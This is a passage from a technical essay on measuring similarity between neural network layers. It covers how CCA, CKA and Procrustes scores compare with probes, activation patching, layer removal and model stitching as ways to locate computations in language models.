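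The formula can produce a trend across layers even when every layer adds the same amount. Suppose the state starts with a variance of 1 and each of six layers adds an independent update of variance 1. The distances are then 0.29, 0.18, 0.13, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.07. The curve of the 2019 translation encoder also falls steadily, but probably for a different reason, because the 2019 models normalised the sum after every addition, which stops the state from growing. Most later models don't, so their distances should fall with depth because of that growth alone.

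### How many tokens a comparison needs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that invariance to linear maps causes a further problem when data are scarce. Let X and Y be two layers with n tokens and p dimensions, where p is at least n and both matrices have rank n (no token's state is a linear combination of the others). If a score s is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument, then for any third layer Z

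s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

To prove this, we add p − n rows to X to make a square invertible matrix X′, and do the same for Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XA = Y. An invertible linear map therefore takes any such X to any such Y, so the score must be the same for both. With 500 tokens and 512 dimensions, CCA would give a trained layer and a table of random numbers the same score.

The 2019 measurements avoid this problem because they used more than 100,000 tokens for 512 dimensions, or about 195 tokens per dimension. If two layers of that size were unrelated, their average canonical correlation would be about 0.06 and the largest about 0.14, assuming independent tokens. Tokens from the same sentence aren't independent, so the real figures would be somewhat higher, but still far below the correlations expected between adjacent layers.

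### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a practical test of similarity scores. It involves training ten networks that differ only in their random starting weights, then finding the most similar layer in another network for each layer of one network. With a good score, the most similar layer should be the one in the same position.

On small convolutional image classifiers, linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, PWCCA 11.1%, SVCCA 9.9% and mean CCA 1.4%. Guessing among the nine candidate layers would be right 11.1% of the time, the same as PWCCA.

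People often cite this result as a reason to abandon PWCCA, but the same paper has a lesser-known test on the ten translation encoders mentioned earlier. Each has 12 sublayers (six attention and six feed-forward), so random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct matches at four points within a sublayer.

| Score | After normalising | After scaling each dimension | After the attention or feed-forward step | After adding the result to the running sum |
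|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Mean CCA | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points, including the running sum, which is the closest of the four to the hidden states of 2019. A nonlinear version of CKA that gives less weight to large distances scored highest there, with 98.1%.

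Sample size may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of network. If every channel at every image position counts as a dimension, the lowest layers of the image classifiers have 16,384 dimensions, and the test used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With about three images per dimension, the theorem doesn't apply, but chance correlations are still high. The average squared correlation between two unrelated layers of that size would be about 0.33. The Transformer test had 75,804 tokens, or 148 per dimension if the encoders had the usual width of 512.

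So PWCCA can identify corresponding layers in the kind of model Voita and colleagues studied. This is a modest result, because a score can rank layers correctly even if its size isn't proportional to anything.

### Random seeds and deleted components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that a distance should respond to changes that affect what a model can do and ignore changes that don't.

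They started with BERT models with 12 layers and 768 dimensions that differed only in their random seed. Corresponding layers are not close by PWCCA, although one would expect them to be because the models perform similarly. Layer 7 of one model is further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, including the first and last. CKA does better and distinguishes layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same one.

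Next, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the original. They called the damage detectable once the distance exceeded that between two seeds. They also trained a linear probe on the remaining components to judge whether film reviews were positive, a task where guessing is right half the time. On the full last layer, the probe was right 80% of the time.

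| Distance | Components deleted before the damage is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

A layer that keeps only about 23 of its 768 components is still closer to the original, as measured by CKA, than the same layer from a second training run. This is because CKA weights variance so strongly.

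The Procrustes distance in the table is an old measure that studies of neural networks had mostly overlooked. It rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain. With both layers centred and scaled to a total size of 1, it equals

d = 2 − 2 ‖XᵀY‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It runs from 0 to 2. Rotations don't affect it, but stretching does, and it weights directions by their variance less steeply than CKA. The next table applies it to the two calculations from the start of this section.

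| What the layer does | PWCCA distance | Linear CKA distance | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the "cat"/"dog" coordinate by 100 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.60 |
| Adds an independent update of variance 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Adds an independent update of variance 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

CKA and Procrustes distances can detect linear maps that CCA distance misses, but all three still grow with the relative size of the update, regardless of what the update contains.

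### Checking distances against behaviour

Both of those tests rely on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues also built benchmarks that measure this by accuracy on a task. They collect many representations and take the most accurate one as a reference. For each of the others, they record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. The rank correlation between the two measures how consistently larger distances go with larger differences in accuracy.

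| What varies | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Probe: is a review positive? | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: is a review positive? | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Whole model on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
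| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Whole model on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Whole model on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA does best when the layer varies and worst when components are missing, while PWCCA does the reverse. Procrustes is always close to the best measure. All of them do badly on the last two rows.

The fourth row shows that some of what looked like oversensitivity to the seed is sensitivity to real differences in behaviour. It covers 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies do about equally well on ordinary examples, but on pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer, their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA distances computed only on ordinary examples partly predict these differences in accuracy. At the last layer,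 the correlation is 0.57 for PWCCA and 0.19 for CKA.

The first two rows are the most relevant to how much a layer does, and a correlation of about 0.8 is respectable. But they test whether layers at a large distance differ in what a linear probe can read from them, on two tasks, with distances that span the whole depth of the model. The benchmark doesn't test the finer comparison of steps between adjacent layers.

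### Why objectives can still differ more than seeds

Voita and colleagues found that representations differ much more across training objectives than across seeds. This is compatible with PWCCA's high sensitivity to seeds because the two results involve different comparisons.

Each layer adds to a running sum, so even directions the model never uses pass upwards mostly unchanged and correlate almost perfectly from one layer to the next. The unused directions in a second training run are unrelated to those in the first. Ding and colleagues suggest that CCA gives these directions too much weight, which would make all layers of one model look alike and any two models look different. PWCCA reduces that weight but doesn't remove it.

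Distances within a model and distances between models therefore have different baselines. The 2019 distances for seeds and for objectives are both between two models, so both include noise from separate training runs. If anything, the comparison was strict, since the models with different objectives started from the same weights and those in the seed baseline didn't. The matching test on Transformers also compares only layers of different networks, which is why PWCCA can do well on it and still fail Ding and colleagues' seed test.

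This criticism does little to weaken the claim that objectives affect the layers, but it is a bigger problem for the curves of distance between adjacent layers. The seed distance is the wrong baseline for those curves, and comparing the translation encoder's curve with the language model's assumes that equal distances mean equal amounts of processing in both. The translation encoder's curve will be lower if the encoder merely makes smaller updates relative to its states.

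### Small changes that matter

Similarity between layers can be a good sign that the upper ones do little. Kornblith and colleagues made convolutional networks deeper by repeating their layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but accuracy fell to 91.3% at eight times the original depth. More than half the layers of the deepest network were very similar to the last layer, as measured by linear CKA. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped rising less than halfway up that network, so the similar layers contributed almost nothing.

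Many researchers judge a layer's importance in a trained language model by one minus the cosine similarity between a token's state before the layer and its state after. This score isn't the same as PWCCA distance, and the two differ for rotations, for example. But for an independent update of relative variance v in a state with many dimensions, the cosine is also about 1/√(1 + v), so a layer that makes a small update looks unimportant by either measure.

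In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed the layers of three language models one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. They did not test the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important. Layers that changed the direction of the states more tended to matter more, but the correlation was only 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. OLMo's layer 16 barely changes the direction of the states, yet removing it cuts accuracy by 66% on average.

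Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Random ranks would be wrong 96.4% of the time, but even a good score would seldom get the exact rank among 28 layers, so the 93.8% figure makes the score look worse than it is. Their rate of substantial errors, 53.6%, is a better measure of how well the score ranks layers.

They prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily bad. For any dataset of distinct inputs and any small number ε, there is a Transformer with perfect accuracy whose least-changing layer has a cosine score of ε, and removing that layer makes every answer wrong. The construction relies on later layers amplifying the small change and on the other layers making large changes in dimensions that don't affect the output. This contrived example shows only that such a mismatch is possible, but OLMo's layer 16 suggests that something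 similar happens in practice.

How much a layer does also depends on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduces the model's accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of programming problems. The cosine scores hardly vary between datasets.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate a part of a layer's work that comparing states doesn't reveal. If layer i adds the update gᵢ(h) to a state h, the part of a later layer j's update that exists only because of layer i is

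gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

They measured this joint component for adjacent layers in seven language models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. At the earliest available checkpoint, it was 0.30 to 0.43 times as long as layer j's whole update, and by the end of training this ratio had risen to between 0.52 and 0.80. The definition extends to larger groups of layers by subtracting everything that smaller groups explain.

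Then they deleted the joint component from the running model, and in a control run they deleted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Deleting the joint component damaged the model's predictions more in all 35 combinations of model and group size, and more than 100 times as much in the largest models. Because the two changes were equally large, this is the clearest evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

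Similarity scores are still somewhat informative, since in all seven models, layers with more similar states by CKA tended to have smaller joint components. But when Kim and Lim used each measure to choose blocks of layers to remove, the choices often agreed in the Pythia models and diverged in Amber, which has 7 billion parameters.

### Outliers

Another weakness of CKA as a substitute for PWCCA is that one extreme token can outweigh all the rest, because CKA squares the variances. Suppose two layers have identical states for 100,000 tokens, with 512 uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance. If one token in one layer moves by about 90 times the typical length of a state, linear CKA falls from 1 to about 0.5, even though the other 99,999 tokens haven't changed. If the token moves much further, CKA approaches 0.0002. In CCA the same token disturbs only one direction, and 511 of the 512 canonical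 correlations stay at exactly 1.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that in many cases one can exploit this kind of sensitivity to change the CKA value easily without substantially changing what the model does. An earlier workshop version, *Deceiving the CKA Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, also characterises simple transformations that change CKA while leaving classes of data just as easy to separate with a linear boundary.

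Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, compared several scores by moving 2% of the points in random directions, first in a set of 1,000 artificial points in 50 dimensions and then in a vision Transformer's representations of 10,000 images. As these points moved further away, CKA fell almost to zero in both cases. PWCCA and SVCCA fell noticeably, but less.

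Their alternative, the triplet similarity index, uses only the order of distances. It is the share of triplets (A, B, C) for which both representations agree on whether A is closer to B or to C. If 20 of 1,000 points move, about 94% of triplets contain none of them, so the index can't fall below about 0.94 however far those points go. The index also has a fixed baseline of 0.5, because two unrelated representations agree on half the triplets whatever their width or sample size. When Soares and colleagues varied the number of points and dimensions in unrelated data, PWCCA, SVCCA and CKA ranged over nearly the whole scale.

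This makes the index easier to interpret than a correlation distance, but it measures something different. An index of 0.9 means that a layer preserved 90% of the comparisons. The remaining 10% could be crucial or irrelevant to the output.

### Too few dimensions

Too few tokens push similarity scores up, but *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* shows that too few dimensions push them down. The problem comes from neuroscience, where researchers can record only a fraction of the neurons in a brain region. With a small sample, the weaker principal components of the recording mix together and no longer match those of the full population. In one simulation, the two full populations were identical, so their true similarity was 1, but samples of about 20 neurons gave much lower scores.

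The bias can also change which of two models scores higher. In another simulation, the first model shared the three strongest components with the brain and the second shared the next three. The second was more similar overall, but with 30 neurons the first scored higher because sampling had blurred the weaker components more.

Researchers studying a Transformer can avoid the problem by saving all 512 dimensions. If they keep only a random subset to reduce memory use, the problem returns and affects layers unequally. A layer whose variance is spread over many weak components will lose more similarity than one dominated by a few strong ones, even if both changed equally.

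### Controls for a distance between layers

A curve of distances between adjacent layers can still be informative if the researcher rules out the simpler explanations:

1. **Chance.** Use at least a hundred tokens per dimension, keep all the dimensions, and plot the score for shuffled tokens beside the real one. Drawing tokens from many different sentences makes them more nearly independent.
2. **The size of the update.** At each layer, measure the variance of the update relative to the state and plot 1 − 1/√(1 + v), the distance that an independent update of that size would produce. If the real curve has the same shape, it may show little more than how large the updates are. A real distance well below this level means that much of the update is a linear function of the state.
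3. **Linear reshaping.** Compute Procrustes distance as well as PWCCA. If Procrustes distance is large and PWCCA distance is close to 0, the layer has mostly stretched or squeezed the space.
4. **Outliers.** Repeat the calculation without the 1% of tokens with the longest states, especially for CKA.
5. **Training runs.** Plot the whole curve for several seeds and for an untrained model. A dip at layer 4 that moves to layer 2 with another seed says little about the objective.
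6. **The exact formula.** State which layer supplied the PWCCA weights, or average both directions. For CKA, name the kernel and the estimator. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 versions of CKA in five code libraries, and they gave widely different scores for the same pair of datasets. No simple conversion links them, so two studies that both report "CKA" may not be comparable.
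7. **Behaviour.** Remove each layer in turn, measure the loss on the task of interest, and report how well the distances predict it.

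## Whether these measures can locate a computation

Suppose a curve for the word "bank" changes sharply at layer 4, and a researcher concludes that this is where the model works out which meaning the word has. That could mean any of four things:

1. The meaning is present in the state after layer 4.
2. The meaning is easy to read from that state, for example with a linear decoder.
3. Layer 4 computed the meaning, instead of receiving it from a lower layer or another position.
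4. The model's output depends on the meaning stored there.

True mutual information measures whether a property is present in a representation, and usable information measures how easily the property can be read from it. Neither can show where the model computed the property or whether the output depends on it.

### Two signs and their product

A small example shows how the four claims differ. Suppose a state holds two independent random signs, x and y, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The next layer keeps both and writes their product, xy, into a third coordinate that was zero before.

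Since x and y together determine the product, its true mutual information with the state is 1 bit both before and after the layer. But the product becomes much easier to read, because its correlation is 0 with every weighted sum of x and y before the layer and 1 with a single coordinate afterwards.

CCA between the two layers finds two perfect correlations, because the first layer varies in only two directions. The PWCCA distance with weights from the first layer is therefore 0. Other scores respond to the new third coordinate. Linear CKA is 0.82, and a linear regression on the first layer explains two thirds of the variance in the second. But both numbers would be the same if the third coordinate were a random coin toss instead of the product.

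The jump in correlation doesn't prove that this layer multiplied the signs, either. If a lower layer had multiplied them at another position and attention had then copied the result to this one, the correlation here would jump in the same way.

Suppose three models share these two layers. Model A outputs x and ignores the third coordinate. Model B outputs the product, which it reads from the third coordinate. Model C also outputs the product, but it ignores the third coordinate and multiplies x by y again in a later layer. Comparing these states with each other or with the product cannot distinguish the three models. Correlating the third coordinate with the output separates A from the other two, but not B from C. Separating B from C requires changing the third coordinate and checking whether the output changes.

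### Mismatches in trained models

A property can be easy to decode from a trained network even when the network barely uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies two-layer Transformers that process nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth at each position, but removing the directions they used had almost no effect on task performance. The models relied on the most recent bracket still open, which determines what may close next. Performance collapsed when the single attention connection that carried information about this bracket was blocked.

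*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the opposite mismatch in vision Transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, probes on the image patches that contain objects recover the total count poorly, yet changing those patches' states changes the model's answer. In the final layers, probes on the same patches recover the count accurately, but changing the patches no longer affects the answer. A plausible explanation is that the middle layers hold evidence about individual objects, which attention then combines into a total elsewhere. Someone using probe accuracy to locate the computation would therefore choose the final layers, where these patches no longer matter.

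Probes can also locate a computation too imprecisely. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used interventions to identify a hub at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, whereas a probe along the same direction narrowed it only to layers 0–15. Probes can have similar problems within a layer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) intervened on the features that contributed most to a probe for truthful and deceptive answers, and concluded that many of them don't drive the model's behavior.

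Measures that depend on variance are also biased towards features that account for more of it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. The network was perfectly accurate on new examples for both, and its final layer read both in the same way. But in the layer before that, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. If each feature occupied a single direction, the easy one would count about 3 times as much in PWCCA, 10 times as much in a regression score and 100 times as much in linear CKA.

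The gap is partly due to the order of learning, since it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. It also arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature, such as the product of two signs, in several ways that no linear map converts into one another. Networks trained on the same hard tasks can therefore look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks. Ranking features by variance would underrate a feature that half of the network's task depends on.

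### How patching and layer removal work

These results support the view that locating a computation takes an intervention. The most common one is activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal states. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
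2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject and run the model again. The probability drops to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one position and layer, replace the state with the saved one. Let the remaining layers run as usual.

If the probability recovers to 0.5, restoring the state has recovered (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating this for every position and layer produces a map of where restoring a state helps. Researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once, so the map is less precise than it looks. Hase and colleagues, for example, restored the outputs of five feed-forward blocks at a time.

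Patching a saved state into a damaged run tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer, while removing something from an intact run tests whether the answer depends on it. Voita and colleagues use a kind of removal when they measure influence by blocking attention, but they don't measure the effect on the model's output.

Removing a whole layer is simple in a Transformer because each layer adds to a running sum, so the next layer can take the unchanged state as its input. (Swapping two layers instead keeps both computations and tests whether their order matters.) Hinostroza and colleagues score the damage as

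relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy with it − chance)

and count accuracy below chance as chance. If accuracy falls from 80% to 65% on a task where guessing is right half the time, the layer's relevance is 0.5.

OLMo's layer 16 hardly changes the states but is crucial, while some other layers do harm. Removing block 23 from Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on a set of mathematics problems but lowered it by about 6% on a set of programming problems.

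They also removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers, choosing them separately for each of eight benchmarks. The original model averaged 70.0%. The smaller model averaged 67.5% when they chose layers by measured damage, and 59.5% when they chose by how little each layer changed the direction of the states. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, the model still got over 75% right after losing 22% of its layers, chosen by damage. Earlier results from pruning by direction had suggested that such reasoning tasks need nearly every layer.

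### Whether a location predicts where an edit works

If patching finds where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a 28-layer language model with 6 billion parameters. For 652 facts the model knew, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one feed-forward weight matrix.

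The tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, edits worked slightly better for facts with a weaker tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found the same result with other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing did somewhat predict success when the edit shared its goal of restoring the true answer from a noisy input. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

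One reason may be that each layer adds its output to a running sum, which later layers take as input. An edit at layer 6 can therefore override a fact stored at layer 15 by adding a signal that has a stronger effect on later layers. Successful editing shows that a location can control the output, but not that it normally does.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to pick the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. A standard edit, which shifts each head's output towards its average for true answers, worked far better at those heads than at random ones. This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

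Then they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, using a training method that favors true answers over false ones. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the 16 chosen ones, and about as well as adjusting heads throughout the model. Of 24 single heads tried at random, five matched the full adjustment, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The standard edit had given the probed heads an advantage because it was built from the same averages that made the probes accurate.

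Localization can still be useful for editing. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections to fix failures of AI agents in five families of models. In Qwen, training only layers 24 to 31, where interventions had the largest effect, required 3.3 million adjustable parameters instead of 15 million. The remaining burden of failures was 0.225, close to the 0.205 from ordinary fine-tuning, and the local edit did less damage to the model's existing abilities. The approach didn't work in every family. The researchers had predicted that the depth at which interventions had the largest effect would show where it worked, but it did not.

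### How interventions can mislead

One fault of interventions is that they can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Suppose that all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough patching of individual coordinates will produce states outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. The paper also found that three popular methods produce such states in real models.

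A departure from the network's usual states is harmless if the later layers don't respond to it. If model B's later layers depend only on whether its third coordinate is positive, a value of 1.5 works as well as 1. But an unnatural state can activate a normally inactive part of the network that happens to produce the expected answer. The researcher would then credit the wrong mechanism.

To test this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model beyond its normal range. Because they could switch the pathways off, Liu and Chen knew which successful interventions had depended on them.

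Rejecting patched states that lie far from natural ones did not reliably remove misleading successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of this distance did worse than chance in every model at identifying the misleading successes, because those states tended to lie closer to natural ones than the genuine successes did. A better check restricts each later neuron to its range in normal runs and measures how much of the answer disappears. This check worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of their values was abnormal.

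In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In one subject-verb agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. That test was deliberately harsh because it trained the intervention to succeed without the directions known to carry the information, so the 30% doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary patching. The 0.8% figure also doesn't rule out a much higher rate of the kind of errors the check tends to miss.

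Later layers can also compensate for a deletion. A model D might normally read the product from the third coordinate but multiply x by y again whenever that coordinate is zero. Deleting the coordinate would then leave D's answer unchanged, even though D normally uses it. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less important, so testing layers one at a time can miss layers that substitute for each other and layers that work together. When they removed a quarter of the Llama model's layers and briefly retrained it, choosing the layers at random did little more damage than choosing them carefully.

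Interventions also test only the features that researchers choose to target. Researchers usually choose them with regression, principal components or clustering, so they may never test a feature that these methods underrate. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can mask the others, making one mechanism among several look like the only one.

The best argument for correlational scores is that they take little compute. A single set of runs provides the states for every layer, while removing N layers one at a time takes N sets. To prune a quarter of Llama 3 8B, Hinostroza and colleagues needed under 9 minutes on average with the direction score and 4.6 hours with the damage score. Patching takes even more compute, since testing every state separately for one prompt of 1,000 tokens in a 32-layer model takes 32,000 runs. A fast score that covers the whole model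 is a sensible way to choose what to test, as long as researchers still run the tests.

### Information estimates with attention blocked

A few researchers have combined the two approaches. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, studied two versions of LLaVA, a 32-layer model that answers questions about images. At each layer, they averaged the states of the image tokens and, separately, those of the question tokens. They then split the information that the two averages contain about the answer into four parts:

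I(image, question; answer) = redundant + vision-unique + language-unique + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose the image contains a sign x, the question contains a sign y, and the answer is their product. Neither source alone helps predict the answer, but together they provide 1 bit of synergistic information.

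The vision-unique part was largest in the lowest layers and then shrank. The language-unique part grew sharply from about layer 19 and made up 82% of the total at the end. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model translates visual evidence into its language states and then reasons there.

To test this, they prevented the question tokens from attending to the image tokens at every layer. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise at the final layer, and that the effects would be weaker where image and question overlap. The table gives the changes in LLaVA-1.6.

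| Task | Vision-unique | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | +18.1% | +25.9% | +8.6% |
| Logical selection | +7.7% | +9.8% | +4.1% |
| Attribute queries | 0% | +25.2% | +10.0% |
| Attribute comparison | −86.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% |
| Attribute choice | +6.0% | −5.0% | −2.1% |
| Category choice | +4.5% | −3.9% | −0.9% |

All three predictions held in two of the six tasks. If each sign were a coin toss, all three would hold in at least two tasks about one time in six.

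The result for spatial relations is a bigger problem for the idea of translation. With the block in place, the question states should contain almost nothing from the image, so if most of the language-unique information had been translated visual evidence, it should have fallen sharply. Instead, it rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits. This is evidence against either the interpretation that the intervention was meant to confirm or the estimates themselves.

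There are good reasons to doubt the estimates. The target is a single number, the model's score for the correct answer, and the Gaussian formula requires a correlation within a trillionth of 1 to share 20 bits with it. The published formulas also force either the vision-unique or the language-unique part to be zero, but both are positive in most tasks. The last step uses only correlations, which are all zero in the sign example, so the method could easily miss synergy of that kind. Wu and colleagues say that synergy stays below 2% of the total, although their table implies 2.5% to 11%. They do warn against taking the absolute values literally.

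Even with better estimates, blocking all 32 layers at once couldn't show which of them matter. Wu and colleagues suggest blocking specific layers as a next step. They don't report how much the block reduces accuracy, which would also help.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's states. Researchers take the lower layers of a front model and the upper layers of an end model, freeze both, and train a linear map with a constant term to connect them. If the combined network performs about as well as the end model, the map can convert the front model's states into what the upper layers need. Stitching tests how states are used more directly than a correlation does, because the upper layers have to produce an output from them.

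However, linear maps can overstate how similar two networks are. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one image classifier on ordinary pictures and another on pictures with an added pixel whose color indicated the class. Without the pixel, the second classifier did little better than chance. Standard stitching still rated the two as highly similar in the deep layers, because both networks' states separated the classes.

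Their remedy changes the images used to train the connecting map. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front model's state is almost the same as for the original. If the front model uses only the colored pixel, the new image must match the original at that pixel but can be noise everywhere else. The end model, which detects cats and trucks, won't detect any in it. They then train the map to reproduce the end model's responses to these images and test it on normal images. Similarity in the deep layers fell to chance for the two classifiers above, but fell much less for two ordinary classifiers with different random seeds.

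This is an improvement for comparing what two networks respond to, although Athanasiadis and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers. It doesn't locate a computation within one network. Both versions of stitching discard the front model's upper layers, so they can't show whether that model used the information. In the sign example, model A's states would work perfectly with model B's upper layers, even though A never uses the product.

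### Which positions can reach which

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, start from the architecture and ask which computations are feasible at a given layer. They assign each token position t and layer l a set I(t, l) of the input positions whose content is accessible there. At the start, each position has access only to itself. An attention layer can then enlarge the set in three ways:

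- Each head adds the set belonging to the position with the highest attention score.
- A head gathers content from the whole sequence.
- A head gathers content from fixed positions, such as the first three, which requires the model to know where each token stands.

If each head reads from only one position, a layer with h heads can make the set of tokens a position has access to at most h + 1 times as large. With one head per layer, a position can have access to at most two tokens after one layer and four after two, so a computation that combines four distant tokens at one position would need at least two layers of attention before it.

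Larger sets are possible but expensive. If each token consists of d numbers and the state has width E, the number of parameters needed to pack a set into the state and unpack it with error ε grows roughly as

ε^(1 − |I|d/E)

where |I| is the size of the set. For an error of 0.01, content three times as wide as the state requires a number of parameters proportional to 10,000, and content five times as wide requires 100 million.

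These sets resemble usable information more than mutual information, because InfoFlow only counts content that the network can retrieve at a reasonable cost.

Yu and colleagues tested InfoFlow by training small Transformers on artificial tasks. One task required D separate searches over all pairs of 64 tokens, and the framework predicted that a two-layer model would need D heads in each layer. For every D from 2 to 6, models with D heads in both layers had a relative squared error of around 0.00001, while removing one head from either layer raised it to between 0.001 and 0.01. On a task that required comparing three tokens at a time, the error exceeded 0.85 with 16 tokens (always guessing the average gives about 1), and neither more heads nor wider states helped.

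InfoFlow could rule out some locations before a patching experiment. If a layer can't yet efficiently access all the tokens that a computation combines, a jump in a correlation curve at that layer needs another explanation. But InfoFlow describes what a network of a given size could do efficiently, not what a particular trained network does. It also covers only tasks where the answer depends on a fixed number of tokens, however long the text, and Yu and colleagues say that its relevance to real Transformers still needs testing.
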